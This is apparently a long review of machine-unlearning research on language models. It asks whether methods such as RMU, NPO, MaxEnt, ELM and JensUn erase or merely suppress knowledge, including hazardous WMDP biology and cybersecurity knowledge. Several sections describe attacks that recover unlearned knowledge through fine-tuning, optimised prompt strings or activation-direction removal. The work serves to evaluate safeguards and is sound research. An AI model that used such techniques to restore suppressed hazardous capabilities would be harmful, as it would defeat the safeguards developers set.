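The tester then has to choose the training length and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The table shows extraction strength after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on both sets. The control is a model that had trained only on the other authors. Neither RMU nor NPO minimises KL divergence on the forget set, so the figures illustrate the test and are not evidence about KL-based methods.

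| Epochs | Learning rate | Never-trained control | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.259 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.270 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.365 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

At the lowest learning rate, training recovers almost nothing, and at the highest it damages the model. A tester who tried only one of these rates would have judged RMU robust. The algorithm that updates the weights also matters. Plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any model at a rate where Adagrad, another common algorithm, brought RMU to 0.597.

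Careful testers therefore repeat the test at several learning rates and report the highest recovery. Lee and colleagues do this at every point in a 500-step run. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried many learning rates on RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

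The control is needed because any model can learn a concept from enough text about it. In the table, the control reaches 0.365 after ten epochs, and by then the training is plainly adding new knowledge. No fixed number of steps separates reviving old knowledge from adding new knowledge, so the unlearned model has to be compared with one that never learned the concept and receives the same training, again at its worst-case rate.

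Controls of this kind are rare for large models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter controls from scratch on data from which automatic filters had removed text on dangerous biology. They then fine-tuned these models on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps, so a test of a few dozen steps would be far too lenient.

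A tester also has to check general ability, because a model that has lost it can resist relearning too. Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn WMDP cybersecurity in Zephyr. Relearning then raised accuracy only from 24.3% to 25.4%, but the model's MMLU score had also fallen to chance. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) likewise found that Llama-3.1-8B recovered little when its general behaviour had collapsed.

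A result is also somewhat suspect if the unlearned model resists relearning more than the control does. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, models that had unlearned a class of handwritten digits relearned it more slowly than a retrained model did, while every model that had unlearned a class of celebrity faces relearned it faster. Slower relearning may only mean that unlearning made that part of the network hard to train, even though it meets the definition of erasure.

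### The recovered share

A simple way to express the result is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

recovered share = (accuracy after relearning − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

In an invented example, the original model answers 60% of questions about a concept correctly. The unlearned model answers 26% correctly, rising to 56% after relearning, so it regains 30 of the 34 points it lost, or 88%. A control model that never saw the concept goes from 25% to 31% under the same training, gaining 6 of the 35 points that separate it from the original model, or 17%.

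| Model (invented figures) | Before relearning | After relearning | Share of the way to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 26% | 56% | 88% |
| Never trained on the concept | 25% | 31% | 17% |

The unlearned model reached 88% and the control reached 17%, and this gap is the evidence for suppression. If the control had also reached 56%, the 88% would show only that models learn the concept easily from the training data. If the unlearned model had stopped at about 31%, the test would not have shown that anything was left to recover.

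Chen and colleagues report a real case in which Zephyr scored 44.6% on WMDP cybersecurity before RMU, 27.0% after it, and 42.4% after further training on retain-set text alone. The recovered share is again about 88%. They had no never-trained control for this benchmark, but the same training slightly lowered the original model's score, to 43.0%, so the text probably taught few of the answers.

The recovered share is unreliable when unlearning removed little. If the score had fallen only from 60% to 57%, a chance gain of two points would count as 67% recovered. Methods that start from different accuracies are also hard to compare, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses versions of each model with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning. Deeb and Roger test on 314 questions in all, which gives each score a sampling error of up to 5.5 points either way. With a test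 of that size, luck could explain the control's 6-point gain in the example but not the unlearned model's 30-point gain.

### Does fine-tuning teach the concept again?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that a relearning test may add knowledge to the model and then count it as recovered. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly. Facts about one invented person should not help the model answer questions about another, so the questions must share patterns that give away some of the answers.

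The scoring method also affected the verdict. On WMDP biology, fine-tuning restored unlearned models to roughly their original accuracy when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter, A to D, as the model's answer. When they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead, the models recovered much less, especially after NPO. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from skill with the multiple-choice format, and Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats.

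They also want testers to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add. Their example is an attack that puts an optimised string of 100 tokens before each WMDP biology question. Such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, and they estimate that the correct answers it produced amount to about 1,430. This proves only that the string could have held the answers. The attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have contained the answers to the others.

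Re-teaching cannot explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which five examples from the retain set raised an RMU model's score on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. Comparison with a control model that was never trained on the knowledge also addresses much of the objection, because patterns in the questions would help that model as well. But for knowledge from pretraining, such a control requires a new pretraining run.

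### Testing on facts the fine-tuning did not mention

Deeb and Roger found a way to do without the control, at least for some kinds of knowledge. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They made a model unlearn all of these facts, fine-tuned it on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If relearning facts like Pac-Man's release date lets the model recall when Juan Carlos became king, that date was still in its weights, and the fine-tuning only undid a general suppression of such facts.

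Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and ran the test on events of the twentieth century, groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they kept only 785 of about 3,260. Each test set had 157 questions and each training set had 628. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They fine-tuned at six learning rates for up to six epochs and kept the best result.

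The "recovery rate" was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger calculate this rate differently from the recovered share defined above. They divide the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, without subtracting what guessing would achieve. In the invented example, if fine-tuning left the original model at 60%, their formula would give 93% for the unlearned model and 52% for a control that knows nothing. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to an accuracy of 53%, or 79% of the loss regained. That is still strong evidence of suppression, but it does not mean 88% of the lost knowledge came back.

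The design also passed a test with a known answer. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so unlearning could not have changed the stored facts. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%. Fine-tuning on some of the birthdays quickly brought it back to 83% on the others.

The results were different when the whole model was taught the birthdays and then unlearned them in the ordinary way. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods but stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy under the same fine-tuning, so the two methods seem to have removed most of the information. An earlier version of the experiment had given the opposite result because some names appeared twice with different dates. Roger describes the error in a post,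 *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, and warns that tests on facts added by fine-tuning after pretraining, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. One dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. A reader of the post suggested that random birthdays are easy to remove because nothing connects them to other knowledge. Roger replied that the dates of historical events are also isolated, yet they were recovered after unlearning.

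Another reader objected that even perfect removal might leave a hole in the shape of Harry Potter, which a little fine-tuning could quickly fill. Roger doubted that this should reassure anyone, since an attacker might exploit the hole too. Deeb and Roger's design also answers the objection, because if the facts are independent, fine-tuning on some of them can restore the others only if the hole's shape encodes them, in which case the information is still in the weights.

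Failing to recover the held-out facts is weaker evidence of erasure than recovering them is of suppression. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent pieces. Tests on skills or whole languages still need a control model that was never trained on them.

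### What should count as unlearning?

The strictest standard is Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. By this definition, a method has completely removed the World Health Organization's founding date, 1948, if the weights after unlearning would be the same had the date been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so accuracy on held-out facts serves as a rough substitute.

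Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset, and they judge success by how close the result is to a retrained model, in either weights or outputs. If only outputs are compared, a model could pass and still relearn the deleted material within a few steps, so they also ask for recovery tests. If harmless fine-tuning brings information back in the unlearned model but not in a retrained one, the information was latent. By their standard, WMDP and RWKU measure suppression, because neither includes a retrained model for comparison.

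They accept that refusing to answer is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs. As a counterexample, they describe a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission. The model might later refuse every problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on those solutions.

Ren and colleagues instead classify methods by intention. They count gradient ascent as an attempt to remove knowledge, and training on refusals or wrong answers as an attempt to suppress it. But the intention is a poor guide to the result, and they themselves conclude that gradient ascent mostly suppresses knowledge. They know of no theory that guarantees removal in a language model, and they consider suppression sufficient for many commercial uses.

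Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, add a level between suppression and "true forgetting", at which the internal traces of a concept are weaker but still present. They consider suppression enough to stop people from extracting copyrighted text word for word, but require the middle level for personal data and true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. They are stricter about hazardous knowledge than Ren and colleagues, mainly because they consider attackers who have the model's weights. Deeb and Roger take a position in between. They think removal is more than safety strictly requires, but a useful target because people tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks.

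### Tests of internal representations

Relearning tests are slow, and they change the model they examine. Researchers can also look for the concept directly in a model's activations, often with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from them. A probe that succeeds and beats a control shows that the information is present, but a failed probe is only weak evidence that it is absent. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

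Another test is to remove a single direction from the model's activations and see whether its answers improve. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, this raised accuracy on the forgotten material for some unlearning methods, while removing random directions had no significant effect. Deleting one direction can hardly supply a large set of facts, so this test largely avoids the objection that it re-teaches the model. Recovery was not confirmed for two other methods, which may have erased the knowledge or left it stored in a form this test does not reach.

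Internal measurements can also predict the outcome of a relearning test. *TRIAGE* measured how much unlearning had changed a model's processing of the target concept. Across 11 models, larger changes went with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65), so a large internal change does not prove erasure. Chen and colleagues instead measured whether unlearning altered the weights that matter more for forget-set text than for retain-set text. Higher scores on their measure went with less recovery (a rank correlation of −0.78). The score takes 25 seconds to compute for a small model, compared with about 30 minutes for a relearning test. It separates broad types of method well but ranks similar methods only coarsely, so it is better suited to screening than to a final assessment.

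In a small enough network, researchers can read stored knowledge directly from the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* does this with a two-layer network to check whether standard unlearning methods remove a concept or only inhibit its expression. Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model. Roger is wary of relying on interpretability to evaluate unlearning, especially when developers have optimised a method against the same test, and trusts fine-tuning more to expose any remaining knowledge.

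## Does the concept return when the outputs match a model that never learned it?

The concept returned in the most direct test so far. Lee and colleagues used the best possible reference for KL minimisation, an oracle model that had never learned the unwanted skill. They took models with the skill, trained them until their output probabilities almost matched the oracle's, and then fine-tuned them on examples of the skill. The models regained the skill much faster than the oracle could learn it.

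Methods such as UNDIAL and ELM only estimate the outputs of an oracle, a model that never learned the concept. If the concept remains after unlearning, a poor estimate may be the cause. Using a real oracle's outputs as the reference rules out that explanation.

### Two skills to forget

Oracles take a lot of compute to train, so Lee and colleagues trained scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2 from scratch. They ran the experiment twice, with a different skill to forget each time.

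In the language setting, the skill is Korean. The original model has about 100 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens of web text, half English and half Korean. The oracle has the same architecture but trained only on the English half. Lee and colleagues measure skill by prediction loss on 500,000 held-out tokens of each language, where lower is better. The original model's loss on Korean was 3.47 nats, a typical probability of about 1 in 32 for the correct next token. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.45. The original model's loss on English was 4.94, but this can't be compared with the Korean figure because the tokeniser divides the two languages differently.

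In the arithmetic setting, the model must forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The questions are equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and simple word problems about marbles or cookies. The models have about 300 million parameters and trained for 1,000 steps, or roughly 100 million tokens. A quarter of the original model's training data was arithmetic and the rest was English text. For the oracle, Lee and colleagues replaced the multiplication and division with more English text. The original model answered 86.75% of the multiplication and division questions correctly, and 87.5% of the addition and subtraction questions.

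### Matching and relearning

The next step was to train two students to match each oracle. The pretrained student started as the original model, while the fresh student had the same architecture but started from random weights. Both minimised forward KL, KL(oracle || student), on the whole mixture of data that the original model had trained on, including the part to be forgotten. On Korean sentences, for example, each student learned to match the predictions of an oracle trained almost entirely on English.

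Matching took about as long as the original training, with one full pass over the mixture in the language setting and 1,000 steps in the arithmetic setting. The peak learning rate was the same as in pretraining for language and higher for arithmetic. In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee observes that most unlearning methods do not change the weights very much. Training this long at these learning rates could have changed them substantially.

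Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the oracle and both students for 500 steps on the skill to be forgotten. The language runs used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the amount the original model was trained on. The arithmetic runs used about 2 million tokens, a quarter of them multiplication and division and the rest English. They repeated each run at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and tested the model every five steps. Their main curves show only the best score at each point.

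The KL divergence approached zero for both students in both settings. The pretrained student then regained the forgotten skill quickly, while the fresh student and the oracle learned it slowly and, according to Lee's essay, at roughly the same speed. The pretrained student was faster at every learning rate and in the worst case. The table covers the language setting.

| | Oracle | Pretrained student | Fresh student |
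|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 billion tokens of English | 1 billion each of English and Korean | none |
| Training to match the oracle | none | about 2 billion tokens | about 2 billion tokens |
| KL from the oracle afterwards | – | close to zero | close to zero |
| Speed of relearning Korean | slow | fast | slow |

Fine-tuning this heavy also teaches the skill to models that never had it. The arithmetic oracle ended at about 50% accuracy under the strongest attack. This is not surprising, because the multiplication and division problems use only numbers from 1 to 20. That gives 400 possible multiplications and 400 possible divisions, and the relearning run had room for at least 1,900 questions, so the fine-tuning data could have contained nearly every answer in the test. The evidence is how much sooner the pretrained student regained the skill than the other two models learned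 it.

### What the fresh student rules out

The oracle alone would have been a weak control because the pretrained student differed from it in several ways besides having once known Korean. The student had learned from another model's probabilities as well as from text, it had processed a billion tokens of Korean during the matching, and its outputs still differed slightly from the oracle's. Any of these differences might have made Korean easier for the student to learn.

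The fresh student shares all three features and still relearned slowly. The two students had the same teacher, loss, data and training schedule, and differed only in their starting weights. The pretrained student's fast relearning must therefore come from something in the original model's weights that survived the matching, which means it does not meet the definition of erasure.

The fresh student also provides a check on the target. UNDIAL's targets taught private facts to a model that had never seen them, as Gu and colleagues found, but the oracle's outputs gave the fresh student no noticeable advantage in Korean or multiplication. So the targets were clean, and the pretrained student cannot have relearned quickly because its teacher had leaked the skill. (Lee and colleagues went on to build a practical method from this observation, by distilling unlearned models into fresh or partly randomised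 networks.)

In the abstract of the published version, Lee and colleagues go a little further and write that training can change a model's behaviour drastically "while leaving its underlying capabilities intact". The relearning curves support a weaker claim, because a student that had lost half of its Korean ability could still overtake one that never had any. To show that the skill was intact, they would have to show that at most a trivial amount of fine-tuning returns the student to the original model's score.

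### Would any experienced network have relearned as fast?

The two students started from different weights, and the pretrained student's weights encoded more than Korean. In the language setting, the pretrained student had processed about 4 billion tokens by the end of the matching, and the fresh student about 2 billion. The pretrained student had also learned to predict two languages. Perhaps a network with that much training learns any further language quickly, whether or not it was trained on it before.

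There is some evidence against this, because the fresh student processed twice as many tokens as the oracle but did not learn Korean noticeably faster. Removing most of the doubt would require another control, such as a student that starts from a model trained on English and Finnish and then learns to match the same English-only oracle. If that student learned Korean as fast as the pretrained one did, the experiment would no longer be evidence that Korean had survived in the weights. The arithmetic setting also lacks such a control, since no student there was first trained on an unrelated skill.

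General experience seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, particularly for multiplication, where it is hard to see how two passes over English text and addition would help. But Lee and colleagues did not control for it, and this is the one doubt about their experiment that could overturn its conclusion.

### How close is close to zero?

Lee and colleagues write that the divergence "tends to zero", which leaves room for a small remainder. Forward KL is very forgiving of the kind of mismatch that matters here. Suppose that, at some position in a Korean sentence, the oracle gives the correct next token a probability of 0.0001. The student gives it 0.001 and divides the rest among the other tokens in the same proportions as the oracle. The forward KL at that position is

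0.0001 × ln(0.0001 / 0.001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0007 nats

which would be invisible on a training curve. But the student's prediction loss on that token is lower than the oracle's by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If that happened throughout the Korean text, the student would start the relearning test with a large head start while its KL divergence was practically zero. Reverse KL would not help much, since it comes to only 0.0014 nats in the same example.

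Neither student's match was perfect, but only the pretrained student's errors would be expected to favour correct Korean. Comparing the two students' Korean losses just before relearning would show whether and how much they did, because a head start that hardly affects the KL divergence has a large effect on the loss.

If a remaining difference in outputs of this kind explained the fast relearning, KL minimisation would look no better as an unlearning method, because a developer would still have a model with almost no measured divergence from an oracle and a skill that comes back easily. But this explanation would weaken the more theoretical claim that two models can have the same outputs and yet differ in how readily they learn something, since the outputs would not have been quite the same. It would also make it more plausible that longer or more precise matching could complete the unlearning.

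A related objection is that the students matched their oracles only on samples of text. The pretrained student might still produce good Korean in a context that is rare on web pages, such as a request for a translation, so its behaviour would not match the oracle's in general. This is no defence of the method either, because a developer can only match outputs on the text available, and few will have as much as Lee and colleagues, whose matching data included about a billion tokens of Korean. By contrast, when they tested standard unlearning methods in the same paper, they used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The relearning text was also similar to the matching text, so the skill came back in the kind of context where the student had learned to suppress it.

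### Small models and broad skills

These models are tiny by current standards, and the language model is not very good. Its English loss of 4.94 means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of less than 1%. An unusually large share of its parameters, about 82 million of roughly 100 million, are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary. This model has 256,000 tokens, with 320 numbers for each. Many of the tokens are pieces of Korean words, which the original model had learned to use but the oracle had hardly been trained on. Much of the pretrained student's advantage could therefore come from the embeddings.

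If so, the experiment would still count as a case of suppression, but it would be a poor guide to large models, in which embeddings are a much smaller share of the weights. The arithmetic experiment makes this less of a concern. All four operations use the same digits and much the same words, so a student could gain little from a few specialised embeddings, and the pretrained student still relearned quickly. Lee and colleagues used a larger model for arithmetic to show the effect at more than one size. But because the task changed along with the size, the two results do not show whether the effect grows or shrinks as models get bigger. A bigger model might have more capacity to retain an unused skill, or it might learn anything so quickly that the oracle would learn the skill almost as fast as the student relearned it.

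The choice of skills also limits the result. Korean is a broad skill, and a few pages of it use most of the common grammar, so a little fine-tuning can plausibly revive the whole language. A single fact, such as the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain, lacks this shared structure. Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning on some isolated facts brought back others, but the models they tested had unlearned by methods other than oracle matching. The arithmetic skill is closer to a collection of facts, because a model could in principle memorise all 800 problems. However, the relearning data covered the same problems as the test, so we can't tell from this experiment whether relearning seven times eight would bring back six times nine. Applying Deeb and Roger's design to a model that has matched an oracle would answer that question. Until then, the conclusion holds for broad skills and is a reasonable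 guess for separate facts.

### One oracle in each setting

One oracle may by chance learn Korean faster than another trained on the same data, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) treats the whole distribution of retrained models as the ideal reference. Lee and colleagues used a single oracle in each setting. They report results over several random seeds for later experiments in their paper, but not for this one.

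The gap is still unlikely to be a fluke. The fresh student is in effect a second model that never learned the skill, and it behaved much like the oracle. The pretrained student was faster than both in two unrelated settings. Repeat runs would mostly help measure the gap, which matters to anyone who wants to know how many fine-tuning steps a model can withstand.

It is less certain that other domains would give the same answer. In *UNO*, a study of image generators, the comparison with a retrained model gave opposite results for handwritten digits and faces. Those models did not unlearn by matching an oracle, so the results do not contradict Lee and colleagues, but they are a reason to test more than two domains.

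### From one objective to all of them

In his essay, Lee draws a much broader conclusion. He doubts that anyone can remove a skill from a trained model both robustly and with little compute, and says of unlearning methods in general, "I suspect that no method will" work. He presents this as a personal view and allows for exceptions, such as models that developers designed from the start so that skills could be removed. He also concedes that he has no formal argument for one of the view's main premises, that fine-tuning revives the old skill because this is easier for the training algorithm than building a new one.

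The oracle-matching experiment is limited evidence because it tests only one objective, forward KL on next-token probabilities, which does not constrain the network's internal computation. Methods that change activations or weights directly might not fail, or might fail for other reasons.

Even if KL minimisation fails with a perfect reference, it could still succeed with a cruder one, which might happen to disrupt the student's weights more while making its outputs worse. But failure with a perfect reference is evidence that better estimates of the oracle's probabilities will not by themselves turn suppression into erasure. For instance, the pretrained student's results suggest that the forgotten articles could still have been easy to relearn even if Unilogit's targets had matched the retrained model's outputs exactly.

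## How well do practical KL-based methods withstand fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning brings back some of the forgotten material in models unlearned with MaxEnt, ELM and JensUn, though in very different amounts. ELM regained about a third of its lost biology accuracy after training on the forget set. JensUn regained between 9% and 36% after training on harmless questions, depending on how long the unlearning had lasted. The tests differ in data, length and scoring, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods. Two experiments compared a KL-based method with other kinds of method under the same fine-tuning, and the KL-based methods did not consistently resist it better.

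### MaxEnt and UNDIAL

Lee and colleagues tried several practical methods for making the small models from their oracle-matching experiment forget either Korean or multiplication and division. MaxEnt, which trains the model towards uniform probabilities on the forget set, had barely worked in Vasilev and colleagues' runs. Here it raised the prediction loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 in 100 steps, close to the 12.45 that a perfectly uniform model would score. Performance on English got only slightly worse.

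The table gives scores after unlearning but before relearning, at one learning rate for each method and skill. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Loss on Korean | Loss on English | Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.47 | 4.94 | 86.75% | 87.5% |
| MaxEnt | 12.38 | 4.99 | 1.25% | 79.5% |
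| Gradient difference | 35.13 | 5.08 | 1.5% | 81.5% |
| RMU | 7.27 | 5.46 | 6.75% | 61.5% |

A loss of 35 means the model typically gives the correct Korean token a probability of about one in two quadrillion. A model that had never learned Korean would have no basis for assigning the correct tokens such low probabilities. MaxEnt's result looks more like what such a model would produce, at least on this measure.

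Neither result lasted when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forgotten skill. They measured the models after 40 and 500 steps, at the most damaging of ten learning rates. For Korean, 40 steps cover at most 650,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of the Korean text in the original training. They plot the scores at these two points without giving numbers, and write that gradient difference and MaxEnt "rapidly degrade under adversarial pressure".

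Any model with uniform outputs would show some early recovery, because a few steps are enough to learn which tokens are common in Korean. A fair test compares the MaxEnt model with one that gives the same uniform outputs but never had the skills. Lee and colleagues made such a model by distilling the MaxEnt model into a fresh network. It learned the skills substantially more slowly than the MaxEnt model relearned them, so MaxEnt had suppressed the skills rather than erased them.

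The same comparison included UNDIAL, which lowers the logit of each token in the forget-set text. Lee and colleagues tried it at twelve learning rates but do not discuss its result separately. They report that their own method, which adds noise to an unlearned model's weights before distillation, offered the best available trade-offs between forgetting and retained ability after relearning. UNDIAL's trade-offs must have been worse, but this does not show whether it withstood relearning better or worse than MaxEnt.

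Lee and colleagues also ran MaxEnt on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model. Even before relearning, MaxEnt could reach a low loss on the benchmark's own forget and retain texts without much reducing the model's accuracy on the biology questions. They suspect that the two collections have enough superficial differences for a model to tell them apart and change its output only on text that looks like the forget set. They had another model rewrite both collections as questions and answers, which removed most of those differences. With the rewritten texts, the noised and distilled versions still resisted relearning better than MaxEnt or RMU alone.

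The WMDP tests used several kinds of fine-tuning, with different texts, formats and lengths. RepNoise, which was designed to resist fine-tuning, withstood some of them but was much weaker against another. This matters for ELM and JensUn, whose developers tested them against only one or two kinds and so may have missed similar weaknesses.

### ELM

ELM's target is the original model's prediction, reweighted towards what a novice would write. Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned Zephyr-7B on the forget set. This set contained 5,000 extracts of up to 700 characters for biology and 1,000 extracts for cybersecurity.

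| WMDP subject | Original model | After ELM | After fine-tuning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 64.4% | 29.7% | 42.2% | 36% |
| Cybersecurity | 44.3% | 27.2% | 29.4% | 13% |

The cybersecurity gain of 2.2 points is close to the sampling error of a test with about 2,000 questions, and it may also be small because there was less text to train on. The biology gain is too large to be due to chance. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that retraining can bring the knowledge back "but it is harder", though they did not fine-tune another unlearned model in the same way for comparison.

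Łucki and colleagues tested an RMU model on the same questions, which allows a rough comparison. Its accuracy before fine-tuning was almost identical to ELM's, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set restored nearly all the accuracy it had lost. ELM reached only 42.2% after fine-tuning on thousands of extracts from the forget set, which should have helped more. At face value, ELM is much more resistant to fine-tuning than RMU.

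The 42.2% is best read as the least that fine-tuning can recover, because Gandikota and colleagues describe only one attack and do not state how many steps they trained for or at what learning rate. In Chen and colleagues' tests on TOFU, an RMU model looked robust at one learning rate, but doubling that rate undid most of its forgetting. It is also unclear how much of the 12.5-point gain was new learning, since the forget set is full of relevant facts and there was no control that had never learned the biology.

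ELM also changes only layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr. This is an efficient way to remove knowledge if those four layers hold all of it, but if other layers hold some too, brief fine-tuning could recover it. Deeb and Roger saw this recovery with their invented birthdays when they restricted unlearning to the half of the network that had not learned them.

### JensUn

Singh and colleagues make the strongest claim of robustness, promising "almost irreversible forgetting" in their subtitle. Their method, JensUn, uses a bounded relative of KL divergence, and its target is a refusal ("No idea") rather than an estimate of what an ignorant model would output. They tested its resistance to relearning using their set of 100 little-known historical facts, 76 of which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct knew before unlearning.

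The relearning set contained 200 questions and answers on well-known facts in subjects such as geography and sport, none of which overlapped with the forget set. Training ran for 600 steps of 16 examples each, or 48 passes over the set. In a preliminary trial, accuracy on the forgotten facts had stopped rising by step 600.

They also varied how long they ran the unlearning. The table gives the percentage of forgotten facts that each model knew before and after relearning. The figure in brackets is the percentage of head-to-head comparisons in general conversation that the unlearned model won against the original, where 50 would mean equal quality. SAM is sharpness-aware minimisation, an addition to NPO meant to keep small changes to the weights from undoing the unlearning.

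| Unlearning steps | JensUn | Gradient difference | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 → 27 (44) | 2 → 51 (18) | 6 → 8 (20) | 23 → 57 (3) |
| 400 | 1 → 24 (44) | 1 → 48 (15) | 10 → 17 (25) | 17 → 56 (4) |
| 600 | 1 → 19 (45) | 1 → 31 (10) | 16 → 19 (30) | 22 → 57 (7) |
| 1,000 | 1 → 14 (46) | 0 → 1 (3) | 14 → 24 (32) | 18 → 58 (9) |
| 2,000 | 1 → 8 (39) | 0 → 0 (3) | 10 → 26 (15) | 15 → 58 (10) |

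After 200 steps of unlearning with JensUn, fine-tuning on questions about unrelated subjects brought back 27 of the 76 facts (36%). After 2,000 steps, it brought back 9%. The quality of the model's answers hardly changed up to 1,000 steps and then slipped a little. With gradient difference, fine-tuning brought back even fewer facts after long unlearning, but by then the model was useless, winning 3% of comparisons.

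NPO models regained fewer facts than JensUn models in every run of up to 1,000 unlearning steps, though they had also forgotten fewer. After 200 steps, NPO had cut accuracy on related facts from 52.6% to 16%, while JensUn had hardly changed it. After 1,000 or more steps of unlearning, the relearned JensUn models knew fewer of the forgotten facts than the relearned NPO models did, and they had given much better answers before relearning.

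Singh and colleagues suggest that longer unlearning is harder to reverse because it moves the model further from its original state. The results fit that explanation for JensUn and gradient difference, but not for NPO, whose accuracy after relearning rose from 8% to 26% as unlearning got longer.

A harder test used the retain set, with 400 questions on related events such as other space missions and volcanic eruptions. The JensUn model that had unlearned for 2,000 steps rose from 1% to 18%, a recovered share of 23%. NPO rose from 10% to 32%, and NPO with SAM from 15% to 55%.

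Both tests used a single learning rate, 0.00001, and neither trained the model on any of the forgotten facts. Singh and colleagues argue that someone who already has the forget set has nothing to gain by recovering it. This is reasonable for private facts, but an attacker may know some of the facts and want the rest. With hazardous knowledge, an attacker may have published papers and need a model that can apply them. One could fine-tune the JensUn model on 80 of the 100 facts and test it on the other 20, as Deeb and Roger did with other methods, to see whether its forgetting survives that too.

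### Are methods without a KL target easier to reverse?

RMU is the easiest of the well-known methods to reverse. Łucki et al. and Chen et al. both restored most of its lost accuracy by fine-tuning on retain-set text. A small 2026 experiment used training data further from the unlearned subject. It fine-tuned existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP biology by six methods on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The original model scores 73.2% on the biology questions.

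| Method | Biology before | Biology after | Recovered share | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

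(ILU is an extra training term meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. IDK-AP teaches the model to say that it doesn't know.)

School mathematics contains no virology, so the fine-tuning cannot have taught the models the answers. But some of the gains may not be recovered biology knowledge. The gradient-difference model scored at chance on MMLU before fine-tuning, and its general knowledge returned along with its biology, so fine-tuning probably repaired a broken model. The two NPO models wrote incoherent text, and their higher multiple-choice scores may only reflect a change in how they chose answer letters.

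RMU is the clearest case of suppression in the table, because its biology score rose by 41 points while its MMLU score fell slightly. But the multiple-choice score may exaggerate how much knowledge returned. The same experiment also tried to recover the knowledge by removing a direction from the activations. When the RMU model changed to a correct answer, its written reasoning supported that answer only 40% of the time. For answers that had been right all along, the figure was 63%, so RMU had evidently also damaged the model's ability to explain its answers. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

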